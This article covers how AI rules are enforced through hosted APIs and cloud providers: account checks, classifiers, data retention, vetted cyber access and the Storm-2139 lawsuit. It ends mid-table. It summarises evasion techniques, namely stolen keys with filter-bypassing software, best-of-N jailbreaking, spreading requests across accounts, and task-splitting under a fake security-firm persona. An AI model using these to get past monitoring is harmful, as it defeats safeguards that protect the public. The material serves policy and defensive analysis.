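# Enforcing AI regulation through cloud services and APIs

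## How hosted AI services work and where a rule can be applied

Enforcing AI regulation through cloud services and APIs means requiring the company that runs an AI model, or the company that rents out the computers it runs on, to apply a rule to its customers. The approach depends on how people get access to the strongest models. The developer keeps the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that together with the architecture make up the working model, in a data centre. Customers' software sends requests to the model and receives answers through an application programming interface (API). A model available only this way is a hosted model, and the company that runs the service and controls access is the provider.

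Every request to a hosted model passes through the provider's machines, so the provider can read it, refuse it or close the account that sent it. A rule that would be hopeless to enforce against millions of individual users looks manageable if a few companies have to enforce it. How well this works depends largely on what each company can see.

### From the account to the bill

Suppose a small firm sells a chemistry tutoring app that uses a model run by OpenAI. When a student types a question, the app adds its own instructions and sends the whole text to the model. The firm is OpenAI's customer, and the student is an end user OpenAI has never dealt with.

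The firm first needed an account. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) compared the controls that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon documented in May 2026. All four tie requests to an authenticated account, which Ansari distinguishes from a full know-your-customer (KYC) check, the identity verification that banks must carry out by law. Anthropic collects identity documents and biometric data only in defined circumstances. OpenAI raises a customer's limits as the customer pays more, through paid tiers that start at $5 and end at $1,000. At this stage a provider may know little more than the customer's email address, payment card and spending record, but it can refuse to provide an account.

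The account comes with an API key, a secret code that the firm's program attaches to every request. The key links each request to an account but does not show who is using it. A stolen or borrowed key therefore still works, unless the firm has restricted it to particular internet addresses, an option OpenAI gives its business customers. The provider can block all requests made with a key by revoking it. It can also limit the rate of use. Ansari recorded a limit of 50 requests and 30,000 input tokens a minute on Anthropic's lowest tier (a token is a word or a fragment of one), compared with 4,000 requests and up to ten million input tokens a minute on the highest.

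A provider can also block requests by location (geoblocking) by comparing the internet address behind each request with a list of the countries it serves. This checks where the connection appears to start, which for the tutoring firm is the firm's server, wherever the student lives. Separate controls determine where the model runs. Anthropic, for instance, lets customers keep processing inside the United States. Even then, Ansari points out, the available records show where a request entered the service and how the service routed it, but do not prove which physical machine processed it. A rule against serving users in some country and a rule against data leaving a country therefore need different checks.

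Then an input classifier, an automated filter, scores the text. OpenAI introduced one with GPT-5 that sorts requests by risk. It currently acts on suspicious biology and chemistry requests, so the tutoring firm may well run into it. An organisation that repeatedly crosses the high-risk threshold gets an error and a warning email, and if the requests continue past a set period, usually seven days, it loses access to the model. OpenAI can also hold back an answer while it runs further checks. If a check fails, the student sees no text. According to OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, such a delay does not by itself mean that the user has broken a rule. On some models, though, if an account has recently sent many requests that look risky, OpenAI may run the extra checks on everything the account sends.

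The request now reaches the model, which is also a control because developers train models to decline certain requests. Since the model receives only the text, it cannot distinguish a student revising for an exam from someone with harmful intentions who writes the same sentence.

An output classifier may then check the answer before the service returns it. Providers filter output in quite different ways. Google lets customers set blocking thresholds for four categories of harm, including harassment and dangerous content, and adds filters for child sexual abuse material and personal data that customers cannot switch off. Anthropic filters on its own servers and returns a refusal in a form the customer's program can recognise. Amazon sells its configurable filter as an extra. OpenAI runs its own checks and also offers a free moderation tool that customers have to call separately. Ansari concludes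 that a statute that simply requires "output filtering" would mean something different at each company.

By default, OpenAI keeps prompts, answers and the classifiers' results for up to 30 days in a log it uses to look for abuse. The log can help detect some misuse that is not visible in any single request. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one gets past the safeguards. Each attempt may look like noise, but several hundred from one account form a noticeable pattern.

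Customers with medical or financial records often want the provider to keep nothing, and OpenAI grants approved customers zero data retention, meaning it does not store their prompts and answers. OpenAI still checks single requests, retains images that its scanner flags as possible child sexual abuse material, and logs administrative events such as changes to users and keys. But it can no longer look back at a customer's past requests and compare them. OpenAI previewed a compromise in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), in which automated systems search for patterns across a customer's requests, in storage that the customer controls, and staff receive only the category and severity of an alert. Nobody at OpenAI can check a disputed alert against the text unless the customer chooses to share it.

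Finally, the provider counts the tokens going in and out to bill the customer, and it keeps this count even where it keeps no text. The count is weak evidence of what a customer is doing, but it can show that a small account has started to use as much as a large company.

### The companies in between

This assumes that the tutoring firm buys directly from the developer, but it may instead use a cloud marketplace: Amazon Bedrock, Microsoft Foundry or Google Vertex AI (which Anthropic now lists as Google Cloud Agent Platform). The marketplace then holds the contract, bills the firm and may also hold the traffic. On Bedrock, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, runs each developer's models in accounts that the developer cannot enter. Under terms AWS published in April 2026, it ran automated classifiers over the traffic and might give developers anonymised metrics but not prompts or answers, so Anthropic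 could not read what Bedrock's customers asked its models.

Claude Fable 5, released on Bedrock in June 2026, doesn't let customers keep their data with AWS, where the data from every earlier Claude model on Bedrock had stayed, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). AWS's *Data retention* describes three modes a customer can choose: nobody stores any data, AWS may store data but doesn't share it with the developer, or data may be shared with the developer. Fable 5 works only in the third mode, and Bedrock blocks requests to it from customers who have chosen either of the others.

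Anthropic applies the same policy wherever it sells its most capable models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists those models and says that the policies "follow the model" onto third-party clouds, where text is retained for at least 30 days by default. It is less clear where that text is stored. AWS wrote in June that Bedrock shares prompts and answers with Anthropic, but the December version of Anthropic's guidance says the retained data stays inside AWS. Both could be true if Anthropic's systems examine data stored on AWS machines. Anthropic has also offered some customers a temporary exemption from retention, but its real-time classifiers still apply to them.

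A marketplace can add its own rules to the developer's. Google runs a separate filter for suspected child sexual abuse material on images that customers send to Anthropic's models through its cloud, and it keeps prompts to designated models, and their answers, for 60 days. A customer who reads only the developer's policy will therefore miss some of the rules that apply, as Ansari notes.

The tutoring firm itself, or a reseller that passes its customers' requests on to another company's model, is closer to the end user and can know exactly who the student is. OpenAI sees the student's question and, at most, a label. It asks customers to attach a "safety identifier" to each request, a stable code for each end user that the customer should scramble so that it reveals no personal information. OpenAI can then block one person without blocking the customer's other users. The identifier is optional,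 but customers have a reason to use it, because when OpenAI detects suspicious cybersecurity activity, it may suspend a single labelled user, or the entire organisation if there are no labels.

The reseller makes up the labels, which is the weak point. OpenAI tells customers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts, but it cannot directly check that they do. Gateways, which forward requests to many different models, add another intermediary. Vercel, which runs a gateway, accepts an end-user label with each request and advises sending a session ID for people who have not signed in. A block on a session ID may last only until the person starts a new session.

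The lowest layer of hosted AI is infrastructure as a service (IaaS), in which a cloud company rents out computing power and customers run their own software on it. Some AI developers are among these customers. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examined what such a company can learn without opening its customers' files. The company has billing details and basic data on how hard the hardware is working. From these it can probably tell whether a customer is training a large model or answering requests on a large scale, and estimate the total computation. It cannot tell which data went into the training, or which model is running, unless it looks directly at the customer's code and data. The company can easily cut off a customer, but it cannot easily cut off one dangerous model and leave the customer's other work alone, at least with the methods available in 2024.

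The company that knows who the user is thus tends not to be the one best able to judge the request. A reseller may have both the user's name and the text of the request, but it earns its money by passing requests along, so it has a reason not to block them. The developer has the best classifiers but sometimes has only a scrambled label for the user. The cloud company that rents out the chips has verified its corporate customer's identity but doesn't have the text. A rule aimed at one of these companies is therefore limited by what that company lacks.

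### When the model leaves the building

Every control described so far requires the model to stay on the provider's side of the connection. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) named this arrangement and set out a theory of it. AI researchers at the time were debating "publication norms", meaning which models and methods to release and which to hold back. Shevlane, then at the University of Oxford, proposed that they instead ask how developers should structure access. People can copy a model's file, but they can also use the model without having the file. His main example was GPT-3, which OpenAI offered through an API to approved users, with some uses allowed, some banned and others subject to review.

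He argues against relying on selective release because users who get too little practical know-how cannot use the technology at all, while those who get enough can use it for anything. For example, Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would produce offensive output, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. People who found a substitute online had the full system, and everyone else had nothing useful. Developers also cannot take information back once it is out, and recipients can pass it on.

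Shevlane separates use controls, which govern who may do what with a model, from controls on modification and reproduction, which stop users from removing the use controls. Someone who holds the weights can retrain a model until it no longer refuses requests. Developers who release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give up the second kind of control entirely. On-premise deployment, in which a model runs on the customer's own machines, allows slightly more control if the developer supplies the model under contract. The developer can choose its customers, encrypt the weights, or require a licence key that expires. Shevlane thought these methods less secure than their cloud equivalents and called control over local copies "an uphill struggle".

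| Control | Hosted | On-premise, under contract | Open-weight, on the user's machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check who the user is | Yes, for the account holder | At the sale | No |
| Read requests and keep logs | Yes | No | No |
| Filter requests and answers | Yes | Only while the customer leaves the filter in place | Only if the user installs one |
| Refusals trained into the model | Yes | Until someone alters the weights | Until someone alters the weights |
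| Withdraw access | Yes, by disabling the key or account | When a time-limited licence expires, if the lock holds | No |

The last column assumes that people run the model themselves. But many companies sell access to open-weight models over an API, and they can check accounts, filter and log like any other provider. Ansari points out that retraining can remove the refusals a developer built into the weights, but a separate filter or an account suspension keeps working as long as someone other than the user controls the platform. Whether these controls work therefore depends more on who runs the machine than on whether the weights are public. However, a user who dislikes one company's rules can download the same model and run it at home.

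Structured access concentrates power in the developers, a drawback Shevlane acknowledged. He answered that governments or independent bodies could set the terms of access, much as the law stops shops from selling alcohol to minors. He added that handing out a model freely lets each person use it but gives nobody a say in how others use it. His reply is fair where an outside body does set the terms. Otherwise, the developer decides alone, despite its commercial interest in selling the product.

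### Monitoring, conditioning and restricting

Whoever sets the terms can use the control point to monitor, condition or restrict access. Monitoring means collecting information about who uses a model and for what, whether or not anyone acts on it, as OpenAI does with its 30-day log. Conditioning means serving customers only once they have done or accepted something. Bedrock, for example, withholds Fable 5 until the customer agrees to share data. Restricting means refusing to serve certain people or places, or refusing certain types of request. OpenAI does this when it is highly confident of a violation, by blocking the associated safety identifier.

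Conditions, monitoring and restriction depend on one another. A condition can't be enforced unless someone monitors whether users comply, and restricting a user requires some evidence. Monitoring takes some privacy from every user, nearly all of them innocent, while restriction harms those the system wrongly picks out. That harm can last. OpenAI, for example, says it cannot currently unblock an individual identifier.

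### Why regulators go through intermediaries

Governments have long required private companies to help enforce rules. International standards against money laundering require banks to verify their customers' identities, keep records and act to stop illicit transfers. Airlines check passengers' identities and must sometimes deny boarding. Using banks is practical because money already passes through them and they hold most of the relevant records. Without them, a state would have to build its own surveillance system to get the same information.

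Heim and colleagues argued that the companies supplying computing power for AI are in a similar position to banks. Without information from these suppliers, regulators depend heavily on what AI developers report about themselves, and developers have growing reasons to obscure that information. The suppliers already collect usage data for billing. Each serves several AI companies, and there are far fewer suppliers able to support the most advanced models than there are banks.

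They assigned these suppliers four roles. As a securer, the supplier protects model weights and other secrets from theft. As a record keeper, it stores high-level information about who used how much computing power, so investigators can trace an incident afterwards. As a verifier, it checks that customers are who they claim to be and that their work matches what they have reported. As an enforcer, it slows, limits or cuts off service. In one example, a developer must notify the government before a very large training run, and the supplier withholds the chips until it sees proof of the notice.

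Heim and colleagues proposed these roles for companies that rent out chips. Their definition excluded ready-made model services, though they thought the same roles could help if governments wanted to regulate those services. Ansari argues that the idea carries over to APIs and rates most of the necessary controls as already supported by commercial technology, but he concedes that nobody has worked out the operational details. Tracking large numbers of small requests, many of them generated by other programs, is a different task from identifying a few large customers who book a data centre for months.

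The comparison with banks is weaker in two other ways. A payment record shows an amount and the parties, but a prompt can contain a patient's history or a company's unreleased code, and Ansari considers monitoring individual requests legally closer to communications surveillance than to financial reporting. This objection applies mostly to the developer and the marketplace, which handle the text, and much less to the cloud provider that rents out chips. Anti-money-laundering rules also have a wider reach. They took about thirty years to build and extend across more than 200 jurisdictions, and Ansari credits international coordination with limiting evasion. Heim and colleagues also warned that oversight in one country alone could push AI work into countries with looser rules.

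Shevlane was describing a practice that OpenAI had largely devised for itself, and Heim and colleagues were suggesting additions to a 2023 US executive order that President Trump later revoked. Governments have tried both ideas in law. When Heim and colleagues were writing, the US Commerce Department had already proposed, under the same order, that cloud companies that rent out chips identify their foreign customers. Control over access to a hosted model came later, in June 2026, when a US order cut foreign users off from Fable 5 and its more restricted counterpart, Mythos 5.

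## Monitoring use and closing accounts: the Azure OpenAI case

Providers were closing accounts well before any government ordered them to. In July 2024 Microsoft found that someone was using a customer's API key to make sexualised images of celebrities with DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator. The customer had bought access to Azure OpenAI, the service that hosts OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft revoked the key, but more stolen keys soon appeared on an anonymous message board, and by December the company had sued. In a May 2025 account of the case, Microsoft calls the lawsuit its first over harmful AI-made content.

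### The lawsuit against Storm-2139

Microsoft calls the group behind the images Storm-2139. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), some members wrote the software, others adapted it and sold access, often at several price levels, and their customers made the images. The software sent requests using stolen keys and helped people get past the filters. Microsoft alleges that the group made thousands of harmful images this way.

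An Azure key is a string of 52 random letters and numbers, so nobody is likely to guess one. But customers leak them, for instance by publishing code that contains them. Microsoft initially said it didn't know exactly how the group had obtained all its keys, and later said that customers had left them exposed on a public platform.

Microsoft first sued ten people it could not identify, in the federal court for the Eastern District of Virginia. None of the laws it invoked is about AI or intimate images. The first claim in Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) relies on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking statute, which here required Microsoft to show a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. Microsoft said its investigation had cost well over that. Another claim uses copyright law. Microsoft argues that its key system protects copyrighted software, so using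 a stolen key amounts to breaking a digital lock. The remaining claims involve trademarks, racketeering and Virginia's law on interference with property and contracts. Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* lists the suit as a trademark case.

The anti-hacking claim fits because the defendants were intruders. A paying customer who made the same images with their own key would have broken Microsoft's code of conduct, which bans sexually explicit content, and could have lost the account. Microsoft would have found it much harder to sue that customer for hacking.

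Most of the people Microsoft identified live abroad. To bring them before a Virginia court, Microsoft pointed out that organisations in Reston, Virginia, manage the .org and .net domains, which the group used, and that the group saved its images to a computer in the state. The court issued a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction, which let Microsoft seize a website central to the operation. Microsoft could then redirect the site's traffic to its own systems for analysis, according to CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures*. The court also let Microsoft demand evidence earlier than usual and preserve material stored where the group hosted its equipment. Microsoft had used similar civil suits against malware. Lawfare's *Cybercrime Disruption through Civil Litigation and Equitable Remedies* explains that those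 suits target the domain names and internet addresses that criminals use to control malware.

Microsoft's lawyers wanted to gather evidence as much as to disrupt the operation. In *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content*, Masada expected the seized site to help show who ran the operation and how it made money. The publicity also helped. After the court unsealed the case in January 2025, members of the group began to blame one another. Some posted personal details of Microsoft's lawyers online, and others emailed the lawyers tips. One message described a relay service with more than 3,500 users, but that figure deserves little weight because it came from an anonymous informant who was accusing other people.

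In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants: Arian Yadegarnia of Iran, Alan Krysiak of the United Kingdom, Ricky Yuen of Hong Kong and Phát Phùng Tấn of Vietnam. It had also identified one person in Illinois and one in Florida, but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. It dropped its civil claims against the person in Illinois for the same reason. Seven unnamed defendants had used the tools, and Microsoft accused four of them of making abusive images. The other three had accessed the service but did not appear to have made anything that broke its rules, so checking only for prohibited images would have missed them.

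It is unclear whether anyone has paid damages or gone to prison. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a timeline that runs to June 2026, records that the company seized the domains used to sell access. It mentions no judgment or arrest in this case, though it reports arrests in Nigeria and prison sentences in Egypt for others. Microsoft says the lawsuit strongly deterred the group's members. The panic in their chat channels is some evidence of this, but it doesn't show whether they stopped or moved to another company's service.

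### From a flag to a closed account

The complaint also describes how Microsoft monitored Azure OpenAI in early 2025. A content filter scored each request and each answer for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, on a four-step scale from safe to high, and could block a request immediately. A separate abuse-monitoring system tracked a customer's behaviour over time, including how often the classifiers found harmful content and how severe it was.

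When the two together flagged something, an authorised employee could read the text and confirm or correct the classification. Reviewers could open only flagged material, from secured workstations, and a manager had to approve each period of access. Reviewers for services running in the European Economic Area were also located there. If they confirmed a pattern of abuse, Microsoft emailed the customer, who usually had a chance to explain or fix the problem. Customers who did neither, or whose abuse was severe or repeated, could lose access. OpenAI follows a broadly similar sequence for suspicious biology and chemistry requests.

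This procedure assumes that the customer is responsible for what happens in the account. In the Storm-2139 case, the customers were victims whose keys had been stolen. A warning email would have helped them by revealing that someone else had their key, but closing their accounts would have punished the wrong people. Revoking a key is a better response, although it interrupts the customer's own software until somebody installs a new one, and the thief can continue by using another key.

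Researchers were working on account-level monitoring before chatbots became popular. In *Monitoring Misuse for Accountable "Artificial Intelligence as a Service"* (2020), Javadi, Cobbe and colleagues considered companies that sell ready-made tools for tasks such as translation and face recognition over an API, and asked which technical patterns of use might justify a closer look at a customer. A customer who submits a few dozen faces to a recognition service may be controlling entry to an office, while one who submits hundreds of thousands of different faces may be running a surveillance system. The provider could not tell the two apart from a single photograph. In a follow-up, *Monitoring AI Services for Misuse* (2021), Javadi, Norval and colleagues called such patterns "misuse indicators". They treated an indicator as a reason to investigate, since a large airport and a secret police force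 could produce the same numbers. A provider can use similar records to look for customers who query a model on a huge scale to copy it.

One company's records cover only its own service. Microsoft alleges that Yuen's software was built to use Google's cloud with what appeared to be stolen Google keys, and that Krysiak's and Tấn's versions worked with several companies' AI services. Such a group can lose access to Azure and continue on other services unless Microsoft warns the companies that run them. Microsoft said it was preparing criminal referrals to authorities in the United States and abroad, and it told known victims about the images. It could trace many of the images because Azure attaches a record of origin to every image it makes, though the group's software could remove that record.

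### Why most alarms are false

Malicious requests are rare, so even a very accurate filter will mostly flag innocent ones. Suppose, for illustration, that a provider receives 10 million requests in a day, of which 100 are malicious. Its filter catches 99% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest. It would then flag 99 malicious requests and about 10,000 innocent ones, so only about 1% of the flagged requests would be malicious.

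| Invented example | Malicious requests | Innocent requests | Share that is malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| All requests | 100 | 9,999,900 | 0.001% |
| Flagged by the filter | 99 | about 10,000 | about 1% |
| Still flagged after a second review | about 94 | about 100 | about 48% |

If the provider closed an account for every flag, it would act on about a hundred innocent requests for every malicious one. Reducing false alarms would help much more than making the filter more sensitive, because the filter misses only one malicious request. With a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, there would be about 1,000 false flags, and the share of flags that were correct would rise to 9%.

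Alternatively, the provider can review the flags a second time. Suppose the second review keeps 95% of the true flags and 1% of the false ones. About 94 malicious requests and 100 innocent ones remain, so nearly half of the 194 flags are correct. At five minutes each, staff would need about 16 hours to read them, compared with more than 800 hours for the original 10,100. However, six of the 100 malicious requests get through, one at the filter and about five at the second review.

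The second review can also be automated. Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report* (2025) describes a "funnel" for protecting AI agents from attackers who try to hijack them with hidden instructions. A small, fast language model screens everything and passes suspicious cases to a larger one, which also receives information about what the agent was doing and allows, rewrites or blocks each case. Screening customers for misuse is a different job, but there too it would be expensive to run the larger model on 10 million requests.

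However, the arithmetic assumes that the second review can tell most false flags from true ones. If the review is based only on the same sentence, it may well repeat the filter's mistakes. Both could misclassify a chemistry teacher's question about nerve agents as dangerous. The customer's history provides new evidence. Suppose the 10 million requests come from 100,000 accounts, each sending 100, and false alarms fall at random. The average innocent account then gets one false flag every ten days, and there is less than a 1% chance that any innocent account gets five in a day. If one attacker sent all 100 malicious requests, that account would have 99 flags and would be easy to find.

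In practice, false alarms are concentrated in certain accounts. A firm that tests other companies' security, or the chemistry tutoring app, may set off the filter every day. An attacker can also divide the work among 100 accounts, so that each has one malicious request and looks no worse than thousands of innocent accounts. Stolen keys let the attacker do the same through accounts that already have a history of legitimate use. Ansari lists spreading requests over many apparently separate users among the threats that governance at the point of use has to address. He concludes that the available controls are ready only where the company running the service cooperates and its users have low to medium capabilities. He rates none of them adequate where the company itself works against the rules with a state's resources.

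### What providers say they have caught

Companies publish some results of this monitoring. On October 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts used in Russian and Iranian influence campaigns. The Record described the findings in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). The Russian operators set up a sham research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently did not know whom they were working for. The operators also used ChatGPT to forge documents that could pass as leaks, and officials publicly denied some of the resulting claims. The Iranian operation invented seven journalists and placed almost 100 articles under their names in around a dozen outlets. It also posted AI-written comments on social media, but few people seem to have noticed them.

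Both campaigns used older methods as well as ChatGPT. OpenAI could take away the tool used to forge the documents, but it had no power over the research centre or editors who had already printed the articles. Account bans probably do more damage to an operation that depends on the model for most of its work.

Anthropic's November 2025 report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, describes an attack on about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. A group that Anthropic believes worked for the Chinese state used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and got into a small number of the targets. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each campaign. The operators posed as a security firm testing defences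 and broke the work into small technical tasks that looked harmless individually.

Anthropic detected the activity in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days it worked out how far the operation extended, banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and contacted the authorities. Checks on single requests had missed the campaign. Anthropic found it by looking across many requests, but only after the attackers had broken into some of their targets. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use the same campaign to illustrate another difficulty. The attackers' advantage came partly from the software they had built around the model, and people who know how to build such software can copy it freely even after the accounts are banned.

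It is hard to judge from such reports how well monitoring works, because they describe only the cases a company caught and chose to publish. Outsiders cannot count the campaigns the company missed, and companies rarely say how many innocent customers they suspended. Replacing the invented figures above with real ones would require both numbers. Anthropic's account is detailed, but outsiders cannot check it against the logs.

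### The privacy objection

To find these accounts, a provider must store what its customers write and sometimes read it. In the invented example, the provider examines 10 million requests to find 94 malicious ones, and its staff also read about 100 innocent ones every day. People put medical worries, legal problems and unpublished work into these systems. A hacker could steal the stored prompts, or a court could demand them, even if no employee ever reads them.

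In early 2025, Microsoft kept prompts and answers for no more than 30 days, in the customer's own region and separated by customer. Customers with sensitive or legally regulated data could apply to turn abuse monitoring off if the likelihood of misuse was low and they met extra conditions. Microsoft stored no prompts or answers for approved customers, an arrangement OpenAI calls zero data retention.

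This tradeoff is sensible for a hospital that keeps its API keys safe, but the exemption depends on who the customer is, and a stolen key lets someone else use the service. If a thief used an exempt hospital's key, the provider would have no stored text to review when investigating the thief's activity.

Anthropic has made the opposite choice for its most capable models. Its default 30-day retention rule covers Claude Fable 5 on every platform. The argument for retention is strongest for attacks like the espionage campaign, where each step looks ordinary. It is weaker for a customer with a small, stable workload and little access to anything dangerous, who loses as much privacy as everyone else. OpenAI's proposed compromise, automated searches in storage the customer controls, would preserve the history. But OpenAI's staff could not check an alert without the customer's help, which is a significant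 drawback if half the alerts are false.

US law gives providers considerable freedom to monitor. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 generally bans intercepting other people's messages, but a communications provider may do so when this is a necessary part of running the service or protecting its own rights and property. Providers may also intercept messages with consent, which they usually obtain through their terms of service. The Act also bans accessing stored messages without permission, but exempts the provider.

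The Act is stricter about passing messages on. A company that serves the public may volunteer their contents to the police only in certain situations, such as when someone's life is in danger, or when the company came across the messages inadvertently and they seem to concern a crime. A provider that deliberately searched for evidence may struggle to call the discovery inadvertent, and would then need another exception, such as protecting its own property. Otherwise the police generally need a warrant. Account records, but not contents, can go to any private party, so the Act does not stop one AI company from telling another which email address it has just banned. This assumes that the Act applies. Congress wrote it for telephone calls, email and remote storage, and it is unclear how well a conversation with a model fits those categories.

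Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), by contrast, a company needs a legal basis for handling any personal data. For abuse monitoring, this is often its "legitimate interests", which it has to weigh against the interests of the people concerned. The regulation's preamble recognizes preventing fraud, securing networks and, in individual cases, reporting possible crimes to the authorities as legitimate interests. But the company may collect only what it needs and keep it only as long as it needs it, so it would have to justify a 30-day retention period, not just disclose it. Handling health data and other sensitive categories requires a further justification, and the company can't know in advance which prompts will contain them.

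Two other GDPR rules affect how providers organise monitoring. When a business customer sends its users' data to a model, the provider normally acts on that customer's instructions. A provider that also searches the data for its own purposes takes on legal responsibility for the search. The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Closing an account that a freelancer depends on might qualify, which is another reason to have a person review the flag first. Ansari thinks the law on monitoring at the point of use is less developed than the technology, and that this limits what providers can realistically deploy.

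### Monitoring across a whole cloud

Microsoft monitors use of Azure OpenAI, a service in which it hosts the model and handles the text. Some researchers want cloud companies to look for misuse more widely, including among customers who rent computers and run models themselves. One reason is that newer models often give better answers when they use more computation on a problem, so an attacker who uses enough of it can get more out of a model than its developer found in testing. Heavy use would then be a warning sign, and the cloud company is well placed to notice it.

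Goemans and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, examined this idea in June 2026 and were doubtful. One of the methods they considered was checking cloud customers' identities, which critics say conflicts with privacy rules. Another was using automated systems to read the content of a targeted subset of customers' work, keeping logs only when a very precise filter found signs of, say, pathogen development. Where customers run their own models on rented hardware, or have highly confidential workloads, this might require advances in confidential computing, a technique that protects data while it is being processed. Even then, they question whether monitoring on the necessary scale would be legal or commercially viable.

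The last method is to ignore the content and watch for unusual amounts of computation. This intrudes least on privacy, and it might catch misuse such as searching large amounts of code for security flaws. But it works only as long as few legitimate customers use that much computation, and Goemans and colleagues are not sure the misuse would stand out. A company with several thousand busy programming agents may use a similar amount.

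They think the methods are most promising when combined. A suspicious classifier result that coincides with a jump in computation might justify opening a few specific logs, if the provider could do so without exposing other customers' data. They would exempt usage that fits a verified user's legitimate purposes. For example, a security firm searching for flaws on a client's behalf would trigger both signals, and the provider can apply this exemption only if it already knows who the firm is and what work it does.

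## Vetted access to models with advanced cyber skills

Under vetted access, a provider asks customers such as security firms about their work in advance and opens a model or capability only to those who pass a check. OpenAI and Anthropic both built large programmes of this kind for cybersecurity in 2026, as their newest models became very good at finding flaws in software. Filters work badly here because defenders and attackers ask for the same things, so both companies also look at who is asking. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a developer preparing a fix or from someone planning a break-in.

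### One model with different safeguards

Vetted customers often get the same model as everyone else. Claude Fable 5.2 is on general sale and Claude Mythos 5.2 is open only to vetted organisations, but both are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Fable has safeguards that block or limit risky work in cybersecurity and biology. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Mythos scored 75.3% and Fable 74.6%, a gap that Anthropic attributes to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. Customers without approval therefore seem to lose little on ordinary scientific work, but they lose much more if they need to write an exploit, the code that turns a flaw into a working attack.

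OpenAI also loosens the safeguards on its ordinary models for approved customers and trains special versions. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refuses fewer security requests and can examine compiled software for flaws without the source code.

The application process is similar at both companies. The applicant proves its identity and describes its security work, and must meet further conditions for higher levels of access. The provider attaches the approval to a specific account, and the customer's administrator chooses which employees or projects can use it. At OpenAI, the looser settings generally stay off until someone turns them on for a request. A company can therefore give its security team these permissions without extending them to a customer-service chatbot on the same account.

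In return for access, approved customers usually accept more monitoring. Anthropic requires them by default to let it retain their data, and it wants people to be able to review what its automated systems flag. Amazon Bedrock does not yet support that review, so for now the only Bedrock customers who can join are those Anthropic has exempted from retention, even though they are the hardest to monitor. OpenAI decides on approval and zero data retention separately, but a customer with zero data retention must set up a system OpenAI calls Private Safety Processing before using GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised security model.

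### OpenAI's programmes

In 2025, OpenAI introduced organisation verification, a simpler check that required some API customers to show a government-issued identity document before using certain advanced models. The check identified who was behind an account but did not loosen safeguards for security professionals.

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. Individuals could pass an automated identity check, and a small number of organisations could get more permissive models by invitation. OpenAI still prohibited approved users from stealing data, creating malware or testing systems without authorisation. In April it said it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams that defend critical software. It did not say how many it had already admitted.

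OpenAI now runs the programme under the name Daybreak, with two tiers. Daybreak Blue covers defensive work such as analysing malware, responding to incidents and checking that a patch works. Daybreak Red also covers security assessments authorised by the system's owner and controlled research into new flaws. OpenAI reviews each request, and buying a contract does not guarantee approval. GPT-6 Cyber requires another approval on top of Red, and customers must send API requests from approved internet addresses.

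Adults can apply for Blue as individuals, but Red is open only to organisations, apart from a few existing exceptions. Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but only Red loosens the standard safeguards on the newer GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra. An independent researcher with Blue approval therefore faces the same safeguards on OpenAI's best general models as an unvetted customer.

### Anthropic's Mythos models

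Anthropic started with a much smaller group. In April 2026 it announced that it would offer Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, through Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They could use the model to look for flaws in their own systems and in open-source software, and to run penetration tests, which are simulated attacks. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits.

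Anthropic chose the members of Project Glasswing. When it added about 150 organisations in June, it looked for those whose software could cause a catastrophe if attacked. For most partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the new members came from more than 15 countries and that Anthropic worked closely with the US government and others before the expansion. Each new member had to meet security requirements before getting access. A week after the expansion, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and offered existing members an upgrade to Mythos 5. A US order soon suspended access to both models, and officials restored Mythos 5 to some American organisations first.

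In August Anthropic made Claude Mythos 5 indirectly available to customers it had not vetted for direct access. Anthropic argued in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that the greatest risk comes from letting a user steer the model, so its Claude Security product runs Mythos in the background to scan a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes. The customer cannot ask Mythos to write an exploit for one of them. A list of unpatched flaws could still help an attacker who had stolen the code, but considerably less than the model itself would.

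Since October, security teams have been able to apply for Mythos themselves. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers, compared here with OpenAI's two.

| Tier | Who can apply | Main uses | Approval and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
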